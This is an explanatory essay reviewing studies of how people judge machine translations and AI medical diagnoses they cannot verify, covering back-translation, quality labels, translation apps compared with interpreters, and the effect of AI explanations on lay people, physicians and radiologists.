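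Another 65 physicians, who knew no Chinese, decided whether they would give each translation to a patient who reads only Chinese. They first decided without help, and then 30 saw a quality label and 35 saw Google's back-translation. The labels were based on a program that scores translations from −1 to 1. Translations that scored above 0.101 were labeled as having a consistent meaning, those from 0.072 to 0.101 as keeping most of the meaning, and those with lower scores as keeping only some of it. A small difference in score could therefore change the label.

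The labels were often too favourable. Of the nine translations that posed at least a moderate risk to the patient, two got the best label and five got the middle one. A physician who gave the patient only translations with the best label would have made the right decision for 19 of the 28 sentences, but would have handed over four bad translations.

The researchers scored the physicians by confidence-weighted accuracy, which Ki and colleagues later also used:

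*confidence-weighted accuracy* = (1 ÷ *n*) × Σ (*s*ᵢ × *c*ᵢ ÷ 5)

*n* is the number of decisions, *s*ᵢ is 1 if decision *i* was right and −1 if it was wrong, and *c*ᵢ is the person's confidence in that decision, from 1 to 5. A right decision adds 1 to the sum if made with full confidence and 0.2 if made with the lowest. A wrong decision made with full confidence subtracts 1.

The score penalises confident mistakes, but it also rewards high confidence. Someone who gets 15 of 20 decisions right scores 0.30 if she always reports a confidence of 3, and 0.50 if she always reports 5. Help that only makes people more confident will therefore raise the score of anyone who is right more than half the time.

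The physicians' average score rose from 0.112 to 0.196 with quality labels but barely changed with back-translation, from 0.079 to 0.086. Back-translation worked much better for the dangerous errors, though. The table shows how many physicians made the right decision about four of the sentences.

| What the sentence was about | Risk from the translation | With back-translation | With a quality label |
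|---|---|---|---|
| **An epilepsy diagnosis and its drugs** | Life-threatening | 97% | 80% |
| **How often to take two antibiotics** | High | 94% | 53% |
| **Surgeons draining a knee** | High | 91% | 37% |
| **Drinking enough fluids** | Moderate | 89% | 40% |

Physicians with quality labels did better on the good translations, which explains how they could score higher overall. A back-translation from Chinese can sound odd even when the Chinese is fine, so it may have made physicians more suspicious of all the translations. More suspicious physicians would catch more dangerous errors but also withhold more good translations from patients. The physicians were told to assume that an interpreter had already gone through the instructions with the patient, which made withholding a translation less harmful than it otherwise might be.

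Afterwards, physicians rated their confidence in using the tool at work. Ratings averaged 2.6 out of 5 for quality estimation and 1.6 for back-translation, although back-translation had protected patients better from the worst errors.

### Why back-translation can raise confidence without improving quality

The earlier study by Zouhar and colleagues is less favourable to back-translation. English speakers wrote messages for situations such as booking a hotel room, and a program translated them into Czech or Estonian. The writers could revise their English using aids that included back-translation, quality estimation and suggested paraphrases. Native speakers then rated the translations. Back-translation made the writers more confident but didn't improve the translations.

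The studies gave people different tasks. The physicians couldn't change a translation, so they only had to notice a problem to make the right decision. The writers had to find new English wording that would translate better. A writer who sees a mismatch can tell that something went wrong, but not whether the error is in the Czech or in the second translation, or which English words would fix it.

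Revising may also make back-translation a less reliable check. A writer who keeps rewording her message until the back-translated English looks right will stop either when the Czech is correct or when the English no longer reveals the error, and she will feel reassured in both cases. Physicians looking at a fixed translation could not select for hidden errors in this way.

The outcome measures differed too. Mehandru and colleagues counted decisions about known errors, many of them medically serious, and their participants knew which details mattered to a patient. Zouhar and colleagues measured the quality of finished messages, and their writers may have had little to correct. The two results are therefore compatible, since back-translation can help a person decide not to send a bad translation even if it doesn't help her write a better one.

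### Four kinds of help with a Spanish notice

Ki and colleagues tested back-translation against newer kinds of help. They recruited 73 English speakers in the United States who knew little or no Spanish, and analysed the answers of 72. Participants each judged 20 sentences of COVID-19 information with Spanish translations, choosing between "safe to share as-is" and "needs bilingual review before sharing". They judged each sentence first without help and then again with one of four kinds of help, with 18 people using each kind.

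The researchers had planted errors in 15 of the translations. Five of these errors were slight, such as a misspelling or a change in word order, and bilingual reviewers still considered those translations safe to share. Together with the five error-free translations, that made ten good translations and ten bad ones.

Suppose the English sentence is "Some patients have very mild symptoms" and the Spanish translation has "severe" instead of "mild". Error highlights from a quality estimation program would colour the wrong Spanish word according to how serious the error seemed. The model explanation would describe the translation's quality in a couple of English sentences. Back-translation would return "Some patients have very severe symptoms".

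The fourth kind of help was a question-and-answer table. A language model wrote questions about the English sentence, such as "What kind of symptoms do some patients have?" It then answered each question twice, once from the original and once from the back-translation. Matching answers appeared in orange and different ones in blue. For this question, the user would see "very mild" next to "very severe" in blue, so she wouldn't have to find the difference herself.

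| Kind of help | Right decisions before | Right decisions after | Changed from wrong to right | Changed from right to wrong | Confidence-weighted accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Question-and-answer table** | 65.9% | 76.5% | 18.9% | 7.8% | 0.488 |
| **Back-translation** | 60.3% | 71.6% | 18.9% | 7.2% | 0.388 |
| **Model explanation** | 63.4% | 69.3% | 19.2% | 13.3% | 0.353 |
| **Error highlights** | 59.3% | 64.7% | 14.4% | 10.0% | 0.239 |

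The columns don't add up exactly because the published counts of changed decisions differ slightly from the published averages. The paper reports improvements of 9.31% for explanations, 18.7% for back-translation and 16.1% for question-and-answer tables relative to each group's starting accuracy, but its overall average of 8.32% is in percentage points. In percentage points, the gains were 5.4 for highlights, 5.9 for explanations, 11.3 for back-translation and 10.6 for the tables.

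Error highlights were the only method whose gain was too small to be statistically clear. One participant called them useless because they didn't show what the marked Spanish words meant. The question-and-answer group had the highest final accuracy, but it also started with the highest, and back-translation produced a slightly larger gain. The difference in final accuracy between these two groups was not statistically clear, so the experiment doesn't show which method is better.

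With explanations, people corrected as many wrong decisions as they did with back-translation, but they changed nearly twice as many right decisions to wrong ones. Ki and colleagues count every change from right to wrong as over-reliance, even when the change was to hold back a good translation. The next table reports good and bad translations separately.

| Kind of help | Good translations people would send | Bad translations people would send |
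|---|---|---|
| **None** | 73.3% | 49.1% |
| **Error highlights** | 75.3% | 45.4% |
| **Model explanation** | 70.9% | 31.9% |
| **Back-translation** | 80.5% | 37.8% |
| **Question-and-answer table** | 84.8% | 31.3% |

People with explanations let through about as few bad translations as people with question-and-answer tables, but they held back more good ones. Of the 48 decisions that explanations changed from right to wrong, 31 held back a good translation. In those 31 cases, people relied too much on the explanation, but this made them too cautious rather than harming the neighbour. With only 18 people in each group, the smaller differences in this table could be due to chance.

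Participants rated explanations, back-translation and question-and-answer tables equally helpful, at 4.39 out of 5. Lay users may therefore struggle to tell which kind of help improves their decisions most.

The way the researchers made the errors may have made back-translation look more effective than it is. They altered correct Spanish translations and then had Google Translate translate them back into English, so the program was translating errors it hadn't made. A chat model that mistranslates an ambiguous word may reverse its own mistake when it translates the text back, and so hide it. The physician study is reassuring because Google produced both the errors and the back-translations, and physicians still caught most of the dangerous errors.

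Question-and-answer tables depend on back-translation, so any error that back-translation hides is also missing from the table. The questions also come from the English text, so they may not cover an instruction that appears only in the Spanish, such as a second dose.

### When most translations are good

Half of the translations in Ki and colleagues' experiment were bad, which is far more than a user would normally see. Suppose only 5 of 100 translations are bad and people with question-and-answer tables behave as they did in the experiment. They would hold back three or four of the bad translations and about 14 of the good ones. They would make about 84 right decisions, while someone who sent every translation would make 95.

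The delays matter less if a bilingual colleague can look at the doubtful sentences in a minute, so the tables are most useful for choosing which sentences to show that colleague.

The risk of a harmful error also grows with a document's length. Khoong and colleagues (2019) evaluated Google's translations of discharge instructions and found a risk of significant harm in 2% of Spanish sentences and 8% of Chinese ones. If errors occur independently, a 20-sentence text has about a 33% chance of containing at least one such error in Spanish and an 81% chance in Chinese. Current models probably make fewer errors, but a low rate per sentence can still leave a substantial risk in a long text.

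False alarms add up in the same way. If the woman checks a perfectly translated notice of 20 sentences and has a 15% chance of doubting each one, she has about a 96% chance of doubting at least one. She would then need a bilingual person to check nearly every notice, though usually only a few sentences of it.

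## Translating photographs and live conversation

A typed notice reaches a translation model as the user typed it. An app that translates a photograph first has to read the print, and one that translates speech first has to recognize the spoken words. Each extra step can add an error, and many users see or hear only the final result.

Suppose the pharmacist in Lisbon gives the traveller a box of tablets labelled "Tomar 1 comprimido de 8 em 8 horas. Não mastigar." ("Take 1 tablet every 8 hours. Do not chew."). He photographs the label to translate it into English, then asks aloud through the app, "Can I take these with a blood thinner?" The table gives a made-up error for each step.

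| Step | The label | The question | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reading or hearing** | "8" becomes "3" | "With" becomes "without" | The traveller, from the digits on the box or a transcript of his question |
| **Grouping the words** | "Não" ends up on another line, which leaves "Chew" | He pauses, and the app sends only "Can I take these?" | For the label, someone who reads both languages. For the question, the traveller, if he sees a transcript |
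| **Translating** | "Every 8 hours" becomes "at 8 o'clock" | "Blood thinner" becomes a kind of paint thinner | For the label, someone who reads both languages. For the question, the pharmacist |
| **Displaying or speaking** | The last line doesn't fit on the screen | The voice swallows a word | The traveller, if he counts the lines, or the pharmacist, who can ask him to repeat it |

The traveller can't catch a mistranslation himself. In the conversation, the pharmacist may catch one, but only if the Portuguese sounds wrong to her.

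### How small error rates combine

Suppose an app reads 97% of the lines on medicine labels correctly and translates 95% of those correctly. It then gets about 92% of all the lines right (0.97 × 0.95 = 0.9215).

This assumes that a misread line is never translated correctly. *Rethinking Multilingual Vision-Language Translation* (2025) points out that a translation model can sometimes repair a misread line, especially if the error left an obviously malformed word. If the model repaired every misread line, the share would rise to about 95%. The 95% must also be measured on lines from real labels, because a developer who measured it on ordinary sentences would be assuming that labels are just as easy to translate.

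An eight-line label would then have about a 52% chance of being entirely correct, if errors in different lines are independent. They probably aren't, since glare or a crease can spoil several lines at once. In that case, more than 52% of labels would be entirely correct, but the faulty ones would contain more errors on average.

### One model that reads and translates

A multimodal model can translate the text in a photograph into English without a separate program to read it. It then has one overall accuracy rate, instead of separate rates for reading and translation that must be multiplied, but it can still misread the print.

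A multimodal model can also use the picture to interpret the text. "Comprimido" can mean "tablet" or "compressed", and a photograph of a pill box makes clear which is meant. *BOOM* (2025), which describes a translation system for lectures, found that a model given the image did better in most languages than models given only the text, particularly on short labels and signs. *Hy-MT3* (2026) notes that a translator working only from misread text can't recover what the print said.

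However, the direct model's mistakes may be harder to spot. *Reading or Guessing?* (Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues, 2026) compared five open multimodal models with traditional text readers on printed editions in Ancient Greek and Arabic. When the researchers altered characters on the page, every multimodal model strayed further from the displayed text than the traditional readers did. Such models can write fluent text that the page doesn't support. The study tested old editions, not pill boxes, but the same kind of error could turn an unfamiliar drug name into a more common one.

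Direct models also lose accuracy when they have to read text from an image. *DocPTBench* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested models on the same documents as text and as clean page images. It scored the translations with BLEU, which measures how many word sequences a translation shares with a reference version, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model and direction | From the text | From the image | From the image, transcribing first |
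|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemini 2.5 Pro, English to Chinese** | 60.1 | 44.3 | 44.4 |
| **Gemini 2.5 Pro, Chinese to English** | 53.6 | 38.0 | 42.8 |
| **Qwen-VL-Max, English to Chinese** | 69.4 | 41.0 | 47.6 |
| **Qwen-VL-Max, Chinese to English** | 54.3 | 36.3 | 42.3 |

Photographing the documents, with shadows, folds and blur, lowered scores by about another 12% on average. Some of the loss may come from reordered paragraphs rather than wrong meanings, since BLEU penalises both. Scores usually improved when the researchers told the model to write out the original text before translating it (last column). The traveller could also compare this transcript with the box, letter by letter if necessary.

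Neither design consistently outperforms the other. Puchol, Gómez González and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Evaluation of Machine Translation Systems on Images with Text*, tested both on artificial images of black Arial text. Even on these, the better of two reading programs had word error rates of 7.9% to 20.2%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, working directly from the image, got the best scores overall. But from German to English, a chain using the language model EuroLLM-9B scored 39.1, slightly ahead of the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash at 38.3. The chain and the direct models used different translators, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the design.

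### How accurately current models translate photographs

*VISTA-Bench* (Lv, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 2,228 pictures, such as menus, road signs and medicine packages, in 22 languages, with a separate marking scheme for each picture. For a picture of a tube of paste for use in the mouth, one requirement is that the translation give the quantity as 5 grams, name the active ingredient and keep the product a paste. A translation that calls the product toothpaste or a skin cream gets nothing for this requirement, which counts for three sevenths of the translation score. It could still earn 57 out of 100 by getting the manufacturer and the grammar right, so the scores don't show what percentage of translations are safe to use.

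GPT-6 Astra had the highest overall score, 77.6. Gemini 3.8 Flash led on health-care pictures with 79.5, but HY-MT2, a text-only translation model, scored 81.7 when people had transcribed and arranged the text for it. Across all subjects, HY-MT2 scored 72.8 from the human version, while its successor, Hy-MT3, scored only 45.7 from text that a reading program had extracted. These two results come from different publications, so the gap is only a rough guide to how much misreading harms translation.

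Lv and colleagues broke down six models' results by source language, and all six did worst on Burmese, where even GPT-6 Astra scored only 51.2. Another model marked the answers, and on a sample it gave slightly higher marks than human markers did. The researchers couldn't recruit proficient reviewers for some languages and instead had people who knew related languages check the material with dictionaries and AI tools, so the marks for those languages deserve less confidence.

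A single score can also hide the errors that matter most. *RxScribe Bench* (Somil, Saini and colleagues, 2026) measured how models read handwritten prescriptions from Indian clinics, with separate scores for errors such as inventing a drug and misreading a legible dose. No model was best on all four measures, so the most accurate model may not be the safest one for a particular label.

### Two people who each understand one half

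The traveller can study the label at his hotel, but a conversation leaves little time to check a translation. He doesn't know how the model translated his words, and the pharmacist hears only the translation. Because neither can compare it with the original, an error that fits the conversation can pass unnoticed.

A listener's reaction sometimes reveals a translation error. If the app's translation mentions paint thinner, the pharmacist will frown or ask what the traveller means, and the traveller will know to try again. Someone reading a translated label gets no such signal. But the listener will only react this way if the mistranslation sounds odd. If the app translates only "Can I take these?" and omits the rest of the question, "yes" is a natural reply, and the traveller will hear it as an answer to his whole question.

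Asking again doesn't always clear up a mistranslation. In the Kansas car search, the trooper's second attempt still left it unclear what the driver had agreed to. The same words may produce the same mistranslation, so rewording the question is more likely to help than repeating it. Doctors often use "teach-back", in which the patient repeats an instruction in his own words. If they are speaking through an app, it must also translate the patient's answer, so a mismatch may come from either translation, as with back-translation.

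Feinberg, Lee-Laminack and colleagues (2026), in *Google Translate Voice App vs. Qualified Interpreters*, cite earlier research on spoken machine translation in which health professionals felt they had achieved their goal in over 80% of consultations but were satisfied with the communication in only 54%. Feinberg and colleagues take this as a sign that clinicians overestimate how well they were understood. It could also mean that clumsy communication was often good enough, since neither figure measures whether the translations were accurate.

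### Apps compared with interpreters

To measure that, Feinberg and colleagues took 14 passages of doctors' speech from recorded consultations. The passages averaged 78.5 words and included "um" and unfinished sentences. In early 2026 a researcher read each passage into Google Translate's voice mode once for each of six languages. Trained interpreters translated the original recordings. Professional translators who hadn't seen the English then translated all the results back into English, and a clinician who didn't know which came from Google Translate and which from the interpreters judged whether the errors mattered medically.

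| Language | Clinically wrong with the app (of 14) | Clinically wrong with an interpreter (of 14) |
|---|---|---|
| **Spanish** | 2 | 0 |
| **Vietnamese** | 2 | 1 |
| **Amharic** | 4 | 3 |
| **Arabic** | 5 | 0 |
| **Swahili** | 7 | 0 |
| **Burmese** | 8 | 0 |
| **All six** | **28 of 84 (33.3%)** | **4 of 84 (4.8%)** |

In one case, a translation turned "Every morning even if you don't have a headache" into "If you don't have a headache every morning." The original is an instruction to take something daily. A patient who heard the translation might skip doses on the days that mattered, or be confused.

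A third of passages contained a serious error, but each passage had several sentences, so the share of sentences with serious errors was probably lower. The test also didn't let listeners show confusion or speakers try again, which might have caught some of the errors. Translating everything back into English could have introduced others, for both the app and the interpreters. The figures for individual languages are rough because each language had only 14 passages. The interpreters' results also varied, and the Amharic interpreter made more language errors than the app, although slightly fewer with medical consequences.

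An app from UTHealth Houston did much better in a simulation with Spanish. Singh, Jaimes Garcia and colleagues (2026), who are from the same institution, tested it in *Evaluating LingualAI*. The app runs a chain of steps, one of which tidies the transcript before translation. Actors performed three scripted ear, nose and throat consultations with 33 lines in all. Nine bilingual clinicians then rated recordings of the app and of certified interpreters from 1 to 5 without knowing which was which.

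Before the test, the researchers decided to count the app as no worse than the interpreters on any quality where its average score was clearly less than 0.30 points behind theirs. The app met this standard for medical terms (4.75 against 4.81) and meaning (4.70 against 4.82), but not for clarity (4.36 against 4.88) or fluency of speech (3.72 against 4.86). The raters often disagreed, and only four of them finished the third consultation.

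Differences in speech, language and scoring help reconcile the two studies. The simulation used scripted Spanish lines, which contain few of the hesitations common in real speech, and Spanish was one of Google Translate's two best languages in the other test. An average rating can also stay high even if one line in thirty is dangerous. The simulation supports using such an app for short, clear sentences in Spanish, but provides little evidence about how well it would translate a rambling explanation in Burmese.

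### What the makers say

Google Translate is free and supported 249 languages in March 2025, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Future of AI*. The article cites a 2022 survey of 1,200 people in which only about 2% of translations involved higher stakes, such as talking to health workers or the police. It also mentions reports that machine translation has harmed credible asylum claims, though these reports don't show how often this happens.

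Isaac Caswell, an engineer on Google Translate, said in BetaKit's *As Google and Cohere expand multilingual AI offerings* that people should not use translation tools unchecked in professional, high-stakes situations. Google also supplies publishers with a disclaimer to put beside translations that no professional has vetted. It includes the words "no automated translation is perfect". This advice is reasonable for a hospital with translators on call, but a traveller with nobody to check the translation can't follow it.

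### Who has to review a translation

A 2010 study of Spanish medicine labels from American pharmacies found at least one error in half of the computer-translated labels, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Accuracy of computer-generated, spanish-language medicine labels*. "Once a day" had become "eleven times per day". "Once" is also the Spanish word for eleven, so a pharmacist who didn't know Spanish could see the word on a label and miss the error. Reuters' *Drug label accuracy lost in translation* (2010) reported that nearly all the pharmacies said pharmacists checked the labels, but that most of those pharmacists weren't fluent in Spanish.

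Those programs are long obsolete, but the American rule on health-care translation addresses the same weakness. It implements Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which bans discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. Under the wording in eCFR, the online edition of the federal regulations, a provider that uses machine translation must have "a qualified human translator" review the result in any of three situations:

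- The text is critical to the rights, benefits or meaningful access of someone with limited English.
- Accuracy is essential.
- The source contains complex, non-literal or technical language.

Discharge instructions with drug doses would probably meet all three conditions. The paragraph was still in the regulations in late July 2026, and an explainer from the National Health Law Program (2025) presents the duties to people with limited English as current.

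Speech falls mainly under a different paragraph of the 2024 final rule. Where patients are entitled to interpretation, the provider must offer a qualified interpreter. The rule defines this as a proficient bilingual person who can interpret accurately and impartially, according to the American Translators Association's *Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act and Language Access*, so an app can't qualify, however accurate it is. The review requirement refers to texts and documents, but the proposed version of the rule counted text-based tools with audio input or output as machine translation, according to Slator's *US Health Agency Set to Mandate Machine Translation Post-Editing for ‘Critical Text’*, so the boundary isn't perfectly clear. Even if the requirement covers speech, nobody could review a live translation before the patient heard it.

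The rule applies to health-care providers, but not to a patient who photographs her own prescription or someone who translates a notice for a neighbour.

ASTM F2575-23, a professional standard, recommends that translation providers label their work as either "bilingually reviewed translation" or "unedited machine translation", according to MasterWord (2025), a language-services company. A label doesn't prevent errors, but readers who can't judge the translation can learn from it whether someone else has. The Section 1557 rule offers more protection if healthcare providers obey it, though patients can't tell from the page whether they did.

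### When there is no interpreter

These comparisons are between apps and trained interpreters, who are often unavailable. Most American emergency departments lack the interpreter capacity to translate written discharge instructions in time, according to *Evaluating the Accuracy of Google Translate in Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (2025). Rural hospitals and community clinics often have few interpreters, especially for languages with few local speakers. Feinberg and colleagues found that the app performed worst in several less common languages, so the people most likely to need it may also get its worst translations.

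The usual substitute for a professional interpreter is a relative or an untrained staff member. Earlier research cited by Feinberg and colleagues found that these helpers make medically important errors more often than professionals do. A relative can at least say that she doesn't know a word and ask the doctor to explain it. Neither the Google Translate study nor the simulation compared an app with a relative, so they don't show which is safer.

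The other alternative is no help at all. *Beyond translation*, a review of AI interpreting in health care, cites a study that found any language assistance improves patients' understanding compared with improvised efforts. Elaine Khoong, who led the 2019 study of discharge instructions, told Kurtzman of the University of California that Google Translate was "more useful than not providing anything at all", even though her own study had found a life-threatening error. The Chinese translation of "hold the kidney medicine", which meant to stop taking it, was an instruction to keep taking it.

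*Comprehension of medication-related information translated from Japanese to Southeast Asian Languages* calls it dangerous to rely on Google Translate alone for information about medicines, but accepts that it's sometimes the only tool. Pharmacists also have simpler options. Japanese pharmacies often use English or *Yasashii Nihongo*, a simplified Japanese, to explain medicines to foreign patients. In Lisbon, the pharmacist could write "8 h" on the box and draw three tablets beside a clock. That would show how often to take them, but the traveller would still need words to ask about his blood thinner.

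## Judging a skin photograph with and without medical training

The man with the mole has no way to judge the model's answer, and an explanation can seem to give him one. If the model calls his mole harmless because it is symmetrical and evenly coloured, he can look at his arm and check both features. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether explanations like this help people notice wrong diagnoses. *Nature Medicine* published the final version in August 2026.

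### Twelve photographs

In spring 2024, the researchers recruited 623 people without medical training. Each person judged 12 photographs, half showing melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, and half showing harmless moles. Beforehand, participants read a short lesson on the ABCDE rule, which lists warning signs: asymmetry, an irregular border, several colours, a diameter larger than a pencil eraser, and evolution, or change over time. They also answered practice questions with feedback.

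The researchers trained the image classifier that supplied the diagnoses. They chose each person's photographs so that this AI was right on ten and wrong on two, close to its usual accuracy. Participants judged every photograph twice, once with the AI's answer and once without, and each person got one of four kinds of help. The table shows how much the help changed their accuracy, in percentage points. The last column is calculated from the two before it and is explained below.

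| Kind of help | Overall | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | Break-even accuracy of the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **The AI's answer and its confidence** | +4.8 | +8.6 | −14.6 | 63% |
| **A heat map of the areas that influenced the answer** | +5.5 | +9.5 | −15.3 | 62% |
| **Similar photographs with the same diagnosis** | +6.3 | +10.9 | −17.0 | 61% |
| **A language model's explanation** | +7.7 | +13.4 | −21.1 | 61% |

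Across all four groups, accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8% with the AI. It rose by 11.1 points on harmless moles but by only 0.5 points on melanomas, a gain that could easily be due to chance.

Someone who copied the AI every time would have been right on 83.3% of the photographs. By that measure, the participants relied on it too little, since they rejected more right answers than wrong ones. But copying would also have meant accepting both of the AI's mistakes, and participants who saw explanations came closer to doing so. The change in accuracy on photographs the AI got right differed from the change on those it got wrong by 34.5 points with explanations and 23.2 points with the answer alone. This difference between the two groups was statistically clear. The explanation group's larger gain when the AI was right and larger loss when it was wrong were not clear when the researchers tested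 them separately, so the individual figures in the table are rough.

### How accurate the AI has to be

Write *p* for the share of photographs on which the AI is right. The average change in accuracy with a language model's explanation is then:

change = 13.4 × *p* − 21.1 × (1 − *p*)

With the AI right on ten photographs out of twelve, this gives 7.65 points, which matches the reported gain of 7.7. The change is zero when the AI is right about 61% of the time (*p* = 21.1 ÷ 34.5), and below that people would do better without it. In Zewe's article *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, co-author Marzyeh Ghassemi similarly attributes the overall gain to the quality of the AI, because a wrong answer hurt people more than a right one helped them.

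The break-even accuracy is almost the same for all four kinds of help. Explanations increased the gain and the loss in roughly the same proportion, so they made people follow the AI more without making them much better at telling when to follow it. Kim and colleagues similarly found that explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers to typed factual questions.

A developer deciding whether to add explanations to an existing AI would instead compare an explained answer with a bare one. The explanation raises accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI is right and lowers it by a further 6.5 points when the AI is wrong, so it raises average accuracy if the AI is right more than about 58% of the time.

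These thresholds hold only if people would treat a less accurate AI the same way. They might not, because someone who catches several mistakes may stop trusting it. A less accurate AI might also fail on easy photographs, where lay users can see the mistake. The calculation is most useful as a warning that explanations which helped with one AI may not help with a less accurate one.

### When a missed melanoma costs more than a false alarm

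Average accuracy counts a missed melanoma and a false alarm as equally bad. A false alarm usually means an unnecessary doctor's visit and perhaps the removal of a harmless mole, but a missed melanoma may spread before anyone treats it.

Suppose a person judges 50 melanomas and 50 harmless moles, first alone and then with an AI. The numbers are made up.

| | Alone | With the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Melanomas missed | 10 | 14 |
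| False alarms | 20 | 10 |
| **Right decisions** | **70** | **76** |

Her accuracy rises about as much as it did in the experiment because she raises ten fewer false alarms, but she also misses four more melanomas. If one missed melanoma does more harm than two and a half false alarms, the AI has made her decisions worse.

This did not happen on average in the experiment, where accuracy on melanomas hardly changed. The AI mainly helped by reducing false alarms, which is useful but probably not what someone worried about cancer most wants. The 21.1-point fall combines melanomas called harmless with harmless moles called melanoma, so it doesn't measure how often an explanation led someone to dismiss a justified worry.

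Melanoma is also much rarer among the moles people photograph than it was in the experiment. If it accounted for one mole in 100, an AI that called every mole harmless would be right 99% of the time, well above the 61% threshold, but would miss every melanoma.

### Plausible reasons for wrong diagnoses

The classifier made the diagnoses, and GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that accepts images, wrote the explanations. The researchers gave GPT-4V each photograph with the classifier's diagnosis, right or wrong, and asked it to explain the reasons for that diagnosis to a lay person. They told it to list only the signs it was certain of and not to refuse to answer.

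In one case, the classifier mistook an unusual but benign mole for melanoma, and GPT-4V supported the diagnosis by pointing out that the two halves of the mole didn't match. Xu and colleagues found that the explanations rarely invented a warning sign and more often cited one that was only partly present or hard to see. Checking for invented details would therefore not have protected people from most of the misleading explanations.

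Three dermatologists rated how correct and informative each explanation was. When the AI's diagnosis was right but the explanation was poor, the language model's text raised lay accuracy by about 9 points more than similar photographs did, and by about 11 points more than heat maps. The text apparently persuaded lay users even when dermatologists would have rated it poorly. When the AI was wrong, the explanations also weakened the link between how confident people felt and how often they were right.

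Some participants misjudged both of the photographs that the AI got wrong. Xu and colleagues call these participants deferential. Without the AI, they had been right 65.8% of the time, compared with 72.5% for everyone else. The researchers conclude that the people who most need help are also the easiest to mislead. This is plausible, but part of the gap comes from their definition. Someone who would have misjudged those two photographs without the AI still counts as deferential, and those errors also lower their initial score.

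The researchers had trained the classifier to work about equally well on light and dark skin. With its help, the gap in lay people's accuracy between light and dark skin narrowed from 3.2 to 1.7 points. Other tools may not have the same effect. Xu and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a much less accurate AI widened the gap among primary care physicians.

### Physicians and medical students

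In a second experiment, 153 primary care physicians each looked at 12 photographs and typed up to three possible diagnoses, which was much harder than choosing between two answers. Most photographs showed eczema, Lyme disease, a rash called pityriasis rosea or a rare skin lymphoma. Without the AI, the physicians' first diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time. The AI, which was right on about 79% of the photographs, raised their accuracy by 21.5 percentage points.

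The AI's answer alone helped the physicians most (25.8 points) and the language model's explanation helped least (17.7 points), the reverse of the order for lay people, although the difference could be due to chance. Explanations made the physicians' confidence a better guide to whether they were right. The AI's wrong answers barely affected their accuracy, and Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians can resist its mistakes.

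The low starting point weakens this conclusion. People who are right 11.5% of the time have little accuracy to lose, so a wrong answer from the AI could hardly have lowered their score by 21 points. A physician who replaces her own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong one has followed bad advice, but her accuracy stays the same.

To separate the effect of expertise from that of task difficulty, the researchers gave the same photographs to 320 medical students. After adjustment for other differences, the share of deferential participants was 6.7 percentage points higher among the students than among the physicians. It was also higher among people who knew less about skin disease. The definition of deference complicates these comparisons too, because a student who rejects the AI's wrong diagnosis and types a different wrong one still counts as deferential, and people who know less will do this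 more often.

The comparison is therefore only weak evidence that expertise protects people. A better measure would be how often people adopt the AI's wrong diagnosis.

### Testing an explanation or learning from it

Experts and lay users probably treat an AI's explanations differently. Xu told Zewe that a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI against her training, while a non-expert may use the same explanation to form an opinion. In Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, he adds that a less experienced user can come to treat the explanation as part of the evidence.

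How much an explanation should change someone's mind depends on how much more often it accompanies right diagnoses than wrong ones. In terms of odds:

odds after reading = odds before × (chance of such an explanation if the diagnosis is right ÷ chance if it is wrong)

If an AI is right on ten skin photographs out of twelve, the odds that a given diagnosis is correct are 5 to 1 before the user reads its explanation. If the AI can write an equally convincing explanation for a wrong diagnosis, a convincing explanation should not change those odds. A user without medical training can judge only whether the explanation sounds convincing, so he should learn almost nothing from it about whether the diagnosis is correct.

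A dermatologist can also judge whether the explanation fits the photograph. Suppose she finds that it fits for 90% of right diagnoses and 30% of wrong ones. It then doesn't fit for 10% of right diagnoses and 70% of wrong ones, so when she sees a poor fit, the odds that the AI is right drop from 5:1 to 5:7, or from 83% to 42%. These percentages are made up, but they show how she can get useful information from an explanation that is uninformative to the man.

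A user without medical training can look for a ragged border if the model mentions one, but he doesn't know how ragged a harmless mole can be. Xu and colleagues suggest that naming a feature can change how a lay user sees an ambiguous picture, so that he finds the feature the explanation described. A lesson on the ABCDE rule didn't prevent this in their experiment. Explanations of translations also misled people who couldn't read Spanish, though mostly by making them too cautious.

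### How radiologists used three kinds of answer

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) measured how often experts adopted a wrong diagnosis. In the study, 101 American radiologists each received 20 cases with a short description and at least one CT or MRI scan. Some worked without AI, while the others saw an answer from GPT-4 in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, five possible diagnoses in order of likelihood, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

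| | Diagnosis only | Five possibilities | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| **How often GPT-4's first diagnosis was right** | 75% | 65% | 80% |
| **Radiologists' gain over working without AI** | 5.0 points | 2.5 points | 12.2 points |
| **Followed a right diagnosis with a correct explanation** | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
| **Followed a right diagnosis with an incorrect explanation** | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |
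| **Followed a wrong diagnosis with a correct explanation** | 25.0% | 63.3% | No such cases |
| **Followed a wrong diagnosis with an incorrect explanation** | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was statistically clear. Spitzer and colleagues attribute it to radiologists being better able to assess the AI when they can see its reasoning. The figures only partly fit this explanation. Radiologists followed far fewer wrong diagnoses with the reasoning than with the list of five possibilities, but about as many as with the diagnosis alone.

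The radiologists followed 94.0% of the correct diagnoses that came with mistakes in the step-by-step explanation. If they had checked each step, the mistakes should have made them more doubtful. They may instead have compared the diagnosis with their own reading of the scan and paid less attention to the explanation. In that case, their expertise would still protect them, but the explanation would do little to help.

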